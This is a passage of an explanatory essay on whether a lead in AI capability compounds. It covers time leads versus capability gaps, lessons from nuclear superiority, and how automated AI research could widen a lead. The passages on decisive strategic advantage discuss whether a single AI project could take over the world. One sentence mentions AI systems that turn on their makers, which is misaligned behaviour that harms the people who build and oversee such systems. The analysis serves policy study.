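# Strategic returns to a lead in AI capability, and whether a lead compounds

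## What a lead in AI capability is and how it is measured

A lead in AI capability is the margin by which one actor's AI is better than a rival's. The actor can be a company or a country, and most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China. If one country's AI is six months ahead of the other's, how much does it gain in wealth, military strength or bargaining power? And a year later, will its lead have grown or shrunk?

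Much policy rests on an assumption about whether a lead compounds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how foreign governments may react to American AI, raises the possibility that a small initial lead would compound into a much larger one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes what it calls the durable lead assumption, the belief that an early advantage in AI converts into a lasting geopolitical edge. The case for giving up regulation to gain speed depends on that belief.

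The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions whose numbers developers adjust during training. Those learned numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, released or not. Developers need compute, meaning chips and computing time, to run experiments, train a frontier model, and run the finished model for users. They also need know-how, some of which is in published papers, but companies also keep algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished knowledge of how to train a better model with the same compute.

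A rival without these things can try to get them from other developers. Some developers publish open weights, which anyone can download. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), hire a competitor's staff, or steal from the competitor.

### Kinds of lead

Having the best model is only one way of being ahead. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre (2025), in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China. The first is the race to innovate, which they equate with the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. The second is to adopt AI in military and intelligence agencies, and the third is to adopt it across the economy. The fourth is to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards. The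 fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries would be better off avoiding.

Kahl and Mitre judged that the United States had a narrow lead in the first race and a far more precarious position in the other four. They wrote that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy slowly, while China installs more industrial robots than any other country. Ruzic (2026) takes a similar view of the armed forces in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, where he argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological.

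A lead can also be measured in compute. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around ten percent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* puts the American advantage at about tenfold and observes that it has not produced a durable capability gap. That is a fair point about the quality of the best models, but compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a model of AI research in which total AI labour equals compute multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. By this formula, if two countries have equally good models but one has seven times the compute, its AI can do seven times as much work, even though a ranking of individual models would show the countries level.

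Adoption and model quality can likewise diverge. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) tracks separate gaps in the quality of AI, the extent of its use across the economy, and the hardware available to run it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model appeared to match American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. In a shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma accepts that such efficiency gains can close a capability gap, but says they do not necessarily close the deployment gap and certainly do not close the infrastructure gap.

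A company's released models do not show its full capability, because companies run stronger models internally. In a short online post, Whitfill imagines a leader that uses each model to build the next. A fast follower could use the latest released model to build the one after it, and come out ahead without paying for the earlier steps. Replies to the post suggested that a leader would therefore keep its best models for internal use and release weaker or narrower ones. They cited OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a current example. It says DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs, and OpenAI withholds those models' full chains of reasoning so that competitors cannot train on them.

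Most published comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the best-known record of AI progress on long tasks, covers public models, and its publisher, the nonprofit evaluator METR, warns readers not to treat it as a complete list of the most capable ones. If the leader releases each model three months after finishing it and the follower releases immediately, a comparison of public models will show a six-month lead as three months.

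### Time lead and capability gap

A time lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at the same moment, expressed as a ratio or a difference in score. The press uses both measures. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a performance shortfall calculated by Bloomberg Intelligence, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, refers to a time lead of up to nine months. We can't tell whether the two figures agree without knowing how fast AI is improving.

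Suppose capability doubles at a steady pace, once every D months, and the follower travels the same path as the leader, T months later. The follower is now where the leader was T months ago. Since then the leader's capability has doubled T/D times, so the ratio between them is:

capability gap = 2^(T/D)

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
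| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 512 |

A six-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A leader with twice the follower's capability is a year ahead in the first case and a month ahead in the second. When progress speeds up for both sides, a constant time lead produces a growing ratio between their capabilities. If the ratio stays constant instead, the time lead shrinks.

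A lead counted in ideas is easy to confuse with a lead counted in clock time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued in 2019 that even a gradual transition to advanced AI could let one actor dominate the rest, but later withdrew a key step of the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that this step confused the two kinds of lead. In the review's toy model, each project keeps its ideas secret and discovers new ones at a rate proportional to the number it already has. The leader's surplus of ideas keeps growing, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway.

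No one can directly observe a lead measured in time. Analysts estimate it by finding how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's newest one. That equals the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. The follower may need less time if it can copy the leader, or more if it is short of chips.

### What test scores can show

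The formula assumes a scale on which "twice as capable" means something, and most AI tests, known as benchmarks, do not provide one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. Scores rise slowly at first as models improve, then steeply, then slowly again near the top. On a standard curve of this kind, going from 92% to 98% takes about six times as much improvement in underlying capability as going from 50% to 56%, although both are gains of six points.

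A benchmark's ceiling also obscures a lead, because a leader that already answers nearly everything correctly has little room to raise its score. The gap in scores then narrows even if the gap in capability does not. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to reach this state within one to three years. Test designers can spread the difficulty of their questions more widely, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that this leaves fewer questions at each level and so makes the measurement noisier.

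Two widely used measures cover a broader range of capability than a single benchmark can. One, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale by comparing models that have taken several of the same tests. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A six-month lead is therefore about seven points at the faster pace and three at the slower one. The 90% uncertainty range around a single model's score is often three to five points wide, or roughly two and a half to four months of progress at the faster pace, so a lead of a few months can be hard to detect.

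METR measures AI capability by time horizon. An agent has a two-hour horizon if METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon has doubled repeatedly, and METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of about 197 days over the whole record and about 131 days from 2023 onwards. A six-month lead therefore means a horizon 1.9 times as long at the first rate and 2.6 times as long at the second. These ratios compare task lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an AI with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as useful to a general or a factory owner. METR also says that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

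Recent progress is linear in Epoch AI's points and exponential in METR's hours. Neither is wrong, so whether the gap is widening can depend on which scale one uses. A lead measured in time depends less on the scale, because any two scales that rank the models in the same order across the same dates give the same number of months.

### What a lead buys

Strategic returns are the extra power over a rival that an extra unit of lead gives. Each additional month of lead might add a little power, or the first several months might add almost nothing and the next one a great deal.

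*Against racing to AGI* (2025) frames the disagreement in terms of numbered capability levels. Supporters of a race seem to imagine some level at which AI gives overwhelming power over anyone with weaker AI, including a rival just one level below. If development is more continuous than that, the leader has to get several levels ahead to gain a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that if capabilities improve gradually, other states could keep rough military parity through their own projects. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a much-quoted line that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the context of the line, which is a rapid intelligence explosion in which months separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

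Much of this disagreement is about how quickly capability doubles. Even if each doubling added the same amount of power, a one-month lead would give twelve times as much added power when capability doubles monthly as when it doubles yearly. Kokotajlo reasons similarly that if a 30-year technological lead was enough for dominance during and after the industrial revolution, and the AI transition runs ten to a hundred times faster, then a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Kokotajlo says this is a guess by analogy. When a commenter suggested that the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time, Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and thought a better model would probably work that way.

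A lead may persist, fade as the follower catches up, or compound. It compounds if being ahead causes the leader to get further ahead, for instance because its AI speeds up work on the next model or because income from AI pays for more chips. Whether a lead grows can depend on how it is measured, so one has to specify the measure. In the example of the two cars, the lead in distance grows while the lead in time stays the same.

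The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage in 2014: "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted by Sytsma. An actor might have this ability and be too cautious or too ethical to use it, as Kokotajlo notes, or might try and fail. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the actor's rivals at the time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry that gives this example, adds that dominating the world may require much more than threatening to destroy it. Other sources use different definitions. *Demonstrating Restraint* requires that the actor can sustain its position indefinitely, while *The Manhattan Trap* refers more narrowly to a decisive military advantage over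 states without superintelligence.

A lead can fall well short of all these definitions and still matter a great deal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a strategic monopoly, which would upend the nuclear balance, from weapons that would confer sweeping advantages but leave a rival's nuclear deterrent intact, such as an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018), which discusses AI systems that turn on their makers, proposes the lower threshold of a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society even if the actor has no prospect of ruling the world.

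Sytsma's own term, decisive economic advantage, describes a state of competition in which economic feedback makes an early lead grow until the follower cannot restore the balance on any timescale that matters. It requires no weapon, and a modest lead might be enough to start it. The gains take time to collect, though. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats the arrival of advanced AI as the end of a sprint and the start of a marathon, in which accidents and disruption reduce what each country earns from the technology. On that view, a country that reached advanced AI second but handled the accidents better could still finish ahead.

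## What a lead in nuclear weapons bought, and where AI differs

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for a technology that gives one country power over the rest. The United States was the only country to have them from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and it kept a much larger stockpile for years afterwards. Strategists soon came to think that past a certain number, each extra warhead added very little power. Whether the returns to AI will also diminish depends partly on why this happened with warheads.

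### Why extra warheads add little

In 1946, the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that if 2,000 atomic bombs were enough to destroy either side's economy, it would hardly matter that one side had 6,000 and the other 2,000. The main targets were cities, and the United States had only 92 with at least 100,000 people. An attacker would want spare bombs, since some would miss or never arrive, but once the large cities were gone, little would be left worth bombing. Brodie still expected governments to build more than they needed, because no one could calculate the critical number in advance and a bigger stockpile had some political value.

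All this assumes that the victim can strike back. A country that destroyed its rival's cities and kept its own would have more or less won. A secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, removes that possibility. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis credited Brodie and others with seeing that "mutual kill" matters rather than "overkill". He counted a war as won if the country was better off fighting than making the concessions that would have avoided it. Britain and France won the Second World War by this standard, since a Nazi victory would have been worse for them than the war was. Jervis thought that no country could win an all-out nuclear war in this sense.

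Some American officials used a different test. Harold Brown, then Secretary of the Air Force, worried in 1968 that the Soviet Union might not be deterred if it expected to recover from a nuclear war several times faster than the United States. Jervis objected that this compares the two sides' losses with each other, not with what they were fighting about. Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, went further, arguing that if neither side can launch a disarming attack with high confidence, "force comparisons are irrelevant" (quoted in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest).

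A made-up example shows how the returns to a larger arsenal diminish. Suppose the weaker side has 200 warheads. A first strike that destroys 90 percent of them leaves 20. If the attacker doubles its arsenal and can now destroy 95 percent, the weaker side still has 10 warheads, which could destroy ten of the attacker's cities.

Doubling the attacker's arsenal helps so little because the defender's surviving warheads are mostly ones the attacker cannot find. Suppose the attacker knows where 191 of the defender's 200 warheads are, and each warhead it fires has a 94 percent chance of destroying its target. The left-hand column of results gives the average number that survive in this case, and the right-hand column gives the average if the attacker can find all 200.

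| Warheads fired at each known target | Survivors if the attacker can find 191 | Survivors if the attacker can find all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| 3 | 9 | almost none |

Extra warheads never get the survivors below nine in the left-hand column, but the second warhead is worth a great deal in the right-hand column. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that something like this shift can happen in practice, because better sensors and more accurate missiles let an attacker find and destroy weapons that used to be safe. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, recount that Lieber and Press wrote in 2006 that the United States had reached nuclear primacy or was about to. Lieber and Press also warned then that a rival afraid of a first strike might do something rash. By 2020 they were arguing that competing for nuclear advantage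 is rational and serves American interests.

Governments have often behaved as if Lieber and Press were right. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* lists them among several scholars who find that states have constantly tried to make their rivals' forces less survivable, spending that would make little sense if the nuclear balance did not matter. Preble and Ruiz reply that the rival will respond. It can build more launchers, move them around or hide them better, which puts the attacker back in the left-hand column. The attacker also has very little room for error. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could mean missing as many weapons as the weaker side has in the example.

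Having nuclear weapons doesn't guarantee that a country can retaliate after being attacked, either. In a 1950s essay, republished by Air & Space Forces Magazine as *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that two nuclear-armed countries would necessarily deter each other. He thought the requirements for deterrence were stringent, especially for forces based close to the enemy. So the returns to a larger stockpile flatten only while the rival keeps its forces able to survive an attack, which takes continual work.

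### The monopoly and the missile crisis

Between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so if a nuclear lead ever gave a country political control, it should have done so then. The United States gained much less control than one might expect. Soviet forces stayed in Eastern Europe, and Jervis notes that the United States was deterred from trying to liberate the region even while it had a nuclear monopoly. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. A few months later the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the Western powers responded with an airlift. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, with some help from espionage.

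The United States had too few warheads during its monopoly for this episode to show that the returns to warheads flatten. It started with a handful and had fewer than 200 when the monopoly ended. That might not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The episode does show that a rival without the new weapon can still have ways to deter its use. The monopoly may also have had less visible benefits, such as Soviet restraint towards Western Europe, but we can't observe what would have happened without the bomb.

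By the usual estimates, the United States had about 26,000 warheads in 1962 and the Soviet Union about 3,300, a ratio of roughly eight to one. That October the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and after a standoff the Soviet Union removed them. People who think nuclear superiority matters often cite this outcome. But President Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Jervis wrote that the more evidence came out, the more the outcome looked like a compromise. Preble and Ruiz, who oppose expanding the American arsenal, say Kennedy himself came to regard nuclear superiority as useless.

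The crisis also took place close to Florida, where the United States had a large advantage in conventional forces. That makes it hard to tell which kind of superiority the Soviet leaders were responding to, if either.

### What the studies of crises found

Two studies published in the same journal issue in January 2013 tried to get past single cases, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, compiled data on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with the superior arsenal was more likely to win. The result held after controlling for conventional military strength and for the way states select themselves into crises. Kroenig's explanation is that a nuclear crisis is a contest in risk-taking. Each side lets the danger of war rise until one gives way, and a state that would suffer less in a nuclear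 war can tolerate more danger.

In a simple version of this reasoning, a state gains V if it wins the crisis and loses C if there is a nuclear war, so it should be willing to run a risk of war of up to V/(V + C). If C is 100 times V, the highest tolerable risk is about 1 percent. Superiority that halved the damage would raise that to about 2 percent. This is an advantage in theory, but a leader in a crisis cannot tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent one. Superiority may not halve the damage either, because a rival left with 10 warheads instead of 20 would presumably aim them at the ten most important cities.

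*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examines more than 200 compellent threats, which are demands, backed by force, that a rival change what it is doing. (Deterrent threats are meant only to keep a rival from starting something.) Nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded more than 30 percent of the time. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that compellent threats work best when the challenger could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking territory, and using one would severely damage the user's own interests.

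The two studies measure different things. Kroenig compared stronger and weaker nuclear states, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann's headline figures compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't. A nuclear arsenal could be a poor tool for making demands and still help its owner hold out in a crisis against another nuclear state. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) similarly argues that the findings conflict because nuclear crises do not all follow the same logic, so the results change with the choice of cases, coding and statistical model.

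Later work has mostly cast doubt on the value of nuclear superiority. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* cites a reassessment that found little evidence that the nuclear balance affects the outcome of crises or compellent threats. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev respond to both 2013 studies and, as the title suggests, emphasize an arsenal's ability to survive an attack over its relative size.

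Success rates are a bad guide to power because strong states may ask for more. If a strong state demands 80 percent of a disputed territory, a weak one demands 20 percent, and each gets its way half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong state gains four times as much on average. Success rates also leave out rivals that gave way before anyone made a demand. *Standoffs*, from Sechser and Fuhrmann's later work, quotes Henry Kissinger's warning that Soviet weapons would enter every calculation of risk even without an overt threat.

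Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found that about 30 percent of attempts at nuclear compellence succeeded. They separate crises that both sides chose to enter from threats that took the target by surprise. A state that can see it is outmatched will usually stay out of a crisis, so the states that do enter tend to be evenly matched, and the size of their arsenals then predicts little. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, also by Downes and Glaser, says that signals sent during the crisis decide the outcome in those cases. A large nuclear advantage should help against a target taken by surprise, because that target had no chance to stay out.

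If that is right, the nuclear record is a weak guide to what a sudden lead could do. For most of the nuclear age, each side knew roughly what weapons the other held and had already adjusted its behaviour. A rival that learned overnight that its opponent had a much more powerful AI would be more like Downes and Glaser's surprised target.

### Where AI differs

The main reason to think an AI lead might compound is that the leader can use its AI to help design better AI, whereas having 6,000 nuclear bombs did not make it much easier to invent a better one. But the follower can use its own AI in the same way, so the two may accelerate together. The time lead grows only if the leader's AI speeds up research more than the follower's AI does, and by enough to outweigh whatever the follower gains by copying.

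Software is also far cheaper to copy than a bomb. The United States had spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb by August 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed it, estimated that further bombs should eventually cost about $1 million each. Bombs, too, were expensive to develop and fairly cheap to reproduce, but each one needed its own uranium or plutonium and its own plane or missile. A trained model is a file, so a second copy costs almost nothing.

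The copies still need chips to run on, which makes an AI lead look more like an industrial lead than easy copying suggests. Unlike someone who steals a single warhead, someone who steals a model's weights can also make as many copies as the leader can.

AI leads also go out of date faster. A warhead from 1962 could still have destroyed a city decades later if maintained, whereas an AI developer with a six-month lead loses it by stopping work for six months while the follower carries on. This probably makes an AI lead less valuable for many purposes. But a short lead can have lasting effects if the leader uses it in time, for example to win customers whose money pays for more data centres, or to copy a rival's secrets while its computers are still vulnerable. An old model also doesn't get worse at what it could already do. It becomes less useful only where the task is to beat an opponent who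 has improved, as in cyberattack and defence. Some nuclear leads were short too, such as the American monopoly, which ended within four years.

Brodie could say roughly where the returns to more bombs would run out, because he could count cities. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Better AI might keep producing better drugs, weapons, software and intelligence analysis for a long time, and a country might always prefer to have more of it. Returns could still run out at some unknown point, and for particular purposes they may well do so. For example, an AI that already finds every serious flaw in a piece of software would gain nothing at that task from being twice as capable.

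A more serious objection is that wealth and military technology may not give a country power over a nuclear-armed rival, however much of them it has. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. He argues that contests between nuclear states depend less on resources than on which side cares more and will run more risk. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by the political scientist James Fearon, who expects nuclear states to remain vulnerable to each other after AGI arrives. If so, a leader's AI could keep improving without limit while the leader's power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival levelled off, unless the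 AI could defeat the rival's second strike.

A rival's AI capability is also harder to measure than its nuclear arsenal. A government can photograph missile silos from space and compare numbers of bombers and submarines. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast nuclear technology, which has visible facilities and few civilian uses, with AI, whose military and civilian versions are often functionally identical. A data centre that serves customers by day could do military research at night and look the same from outside. If neither side knows who is ahead, the leader will struggle more to win concessions with its lead, and both sides are more likely to misjudge a crisis.

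This contrast is easy to overstate. American estimates of Soviet missiles were badly wrong in the late 1950s, and submarines are useful because they are hard to find. Large data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide, so a government can at least roughly estimate a rival's compute. Counting warheads may also have been easier than judging what a lead in them was worth. Scholars still disagree about how much the eight-to-one ratio of 1962 mattered.

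Diffusion, the spread of capability from leader to follower, could flatten the returns to AI even if more capability never stops being useful. If the follower reaches every new level six months after the leader, the leader has each level to itself for only six months, however impressive it is. The follower might even use it first. If the leader's armed forces take 24 months to adopt a new model and the follower's take 12, the follower will have it in service after 18 months, half a year before the leader. The leader would then gain more from fixing its own procurement than from spending more on research.

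Returns to a lead in AI would flatten because the rival would soon have the same capability, whereas extra warheads lost their value because the rival could already retaliate with a smaller stockpile. A nuclear follower with a secure second strike could stop building and remain safe, but a follower in AI has to keep catching up. If it ran short of chips, or if the leader's research sped up more than its own, a six-month lead could grow to a year or two, and each new level of capability would be worth more to the leader.

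## How AI that does AI research could widen a lead

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and look for ways to improve the next model, so a company with a small lead might use its better AI to get further ahead. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way. The quotation comes from an essay on export controls, which hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic.

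Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the mechanism in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts with AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher. That AI finds better software, meaning everything that goes into a model except the chips, such as training methods, data and network design. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and these find further improvements. If the process keeps speeding up without new chips, Eth and Davidson call it a software intelligence explosion.

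The AI workforce could be very large. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until the software became more efficient.

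### When the loop speeds up

The easiest improvements tend to come first, so each one takes more research than the last, but each one also enlarges the AI workforce. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month, in a field where two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

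The quantity that decides between these cases is r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, then doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as good. Turned round, each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, so:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

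This ratio is exactly 1 when r is 1. It is below 1, so that progress accelerates, when r is above 1.

| r | Each doubling takes | If the first takes 30 days, the next four take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
| 1 | as long as the last | 30 days each |
| 3 | 37% less time than the last | 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

Progress can be fast even when it is slowing down. With r at 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. With r at 3, infinitely many doublings would take only 81 days in total. Real software must run into physical limits, so r would fall below 1 at some point, but nobody knows how far beyond human-level AI that point is.

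Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect estimates from several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
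| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Epoch AI made all of these estimates except the one for algorithms in general, which Eth and Davidson derive themselves. They divide a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by roughly 7 percent annual growth in the number of programmers, and they warn against relying on the result. The image recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI and ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

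These figures mostly leave out improvements that let AI do new things, so Eth and Davidson raise their best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year and an AI workforce on fixed hardware would not. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last at 0.5, and about 30 percent less time at 2. So their evidence makes an explosion plausible but does not show that one would happen.

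More recent work has not moved the estimate far from 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard model treats enough weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore argues that the cost of running AI has to fall fast enough, and AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or the tasks that only people can do will slow down the rest of the research.

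As with r, the value for each condition has to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the takeover of human tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

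### What the loop does to a race

Now suppose there are two sides, r is 3, and the first doubling takes 30 days. The follower automates its research 30 days after the leader, and from then on its AI, methods and chips are as good as the leader's were at the same stage. Each side's software counts as 1 on the day that side automates its research.

| Days since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Capability gap |
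|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 | 7.5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 75 | 49 | 3.4 | 14 |
| 80 | 660 | 4.2 | 160 |

The follower is always 30 days behind. It reaches 2 on day 60 and 660 on day 110. Yet the leader's software goes from twice as good as the follower's to 160 times as good, without the leader doing anything to extend its lead. If r is 0.7, the same 30-day lead gives a shrinking advantage. The leader's software is twice as good on day 30 but only about 1.2 times as good on day 300.

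The very large gap is also temporary. If physical limits stop all progress at 660, the leader reaches that limit on day 80 and the follower reaches it on day 110. On day 105, the leader's software is still more than 13 times as good as the follower's. So the leader would have about a month to use its advantage.

A lead in time grows only if the leader passes through each level of capability faster than the follower later does. More chips would be enough for this, but better AI would not, because the follower will have equally good AI by the time it reaches the same level. A leader with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling of its software takes half as long. If both sides start on the same day with r at 3, and the leader's first doubling takes 30 days, the leader has doubled its software three times by day 61. The follower does so by day 122, so the leader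 is now two months ahead.

A lead can widen without an intelligence explosion. If the leader doubles its software efficiency every 30 days and the follower takes 60, the gap keeps growing even if neither speeds up. Secret methods can have the same effect as extra chips, but only until the follower rediscovers, copies or steals them.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

Kokotajlo at first overlooked the fixed time lead in the table. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers a gradual transition spread across many companies and countries. It estimates at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could still take over the world if it chose to.

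The essay uses historical examples to argue that a 30-year lead is powerful. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. A critic replied in the discussion that the German army would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied it.

Kokotajlo argues that a project can stay ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. Every project can use whatever the others publish, so the one with the most secrets knows the most in total, even if it produces only a small share of new ideas. Leaks and spies would narrow its lead, but they depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up as much as the technology. Even with spies, the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb.

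Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose picture of the future Kokotajlo had borrowed, thought this got the economics wrong. Companies sell access to their technology and spend the money on developing more. A project that refused to sell would have less money for compute than its rivals and would fall behind. Christiano also thought that AI progress depended more on compute, energy and data than on a few talented people sharing ideas. On that view, a project with more compute than everyone else would already account for a large part of the world's spending.

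Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company can support a project for years, as Google's parent did while DeepMind was losing money. A government could also tax a booming economy to pay for a secret project. But Kokotajlo conceded that if the whole economy is growing very fast, the backers who can afford the leading project one year may be too poor to afford it the next.

Another participant suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic now do roughly this, which weakens Christiano's objection considerably. The objection still has some force because a follower can distil the model or use it for research.

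They disagreed less about countries than about companies. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes a comment in which Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress sped up.

The same review explains why Kokotajlo came to think the original argument had its conclusion backwards. Suppose a leader discovers 10 percent of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90 percent from public research. When public research speeds up, the follower speeds up too and covers the distance to the leader in less time. Keeping a three-year lead while everyone moves ten times faster is then almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the 20th century.

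Whether a time lead holds depends on where the extra speed comes from. If each side speeds up because of its own AI, the follower gets the benefit only when it reaches the leader's earlier level, and the time lead holds. If both speed up on the same date, because they read the same papers or buy the same tools, the time lead shrinks. Kokotajlo still guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the important research would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Automated research could push a company towards that share, because a developer with a million AI researchers of its own would rely less on anyone else's published work.

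### Whether experiments hold the loop back

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

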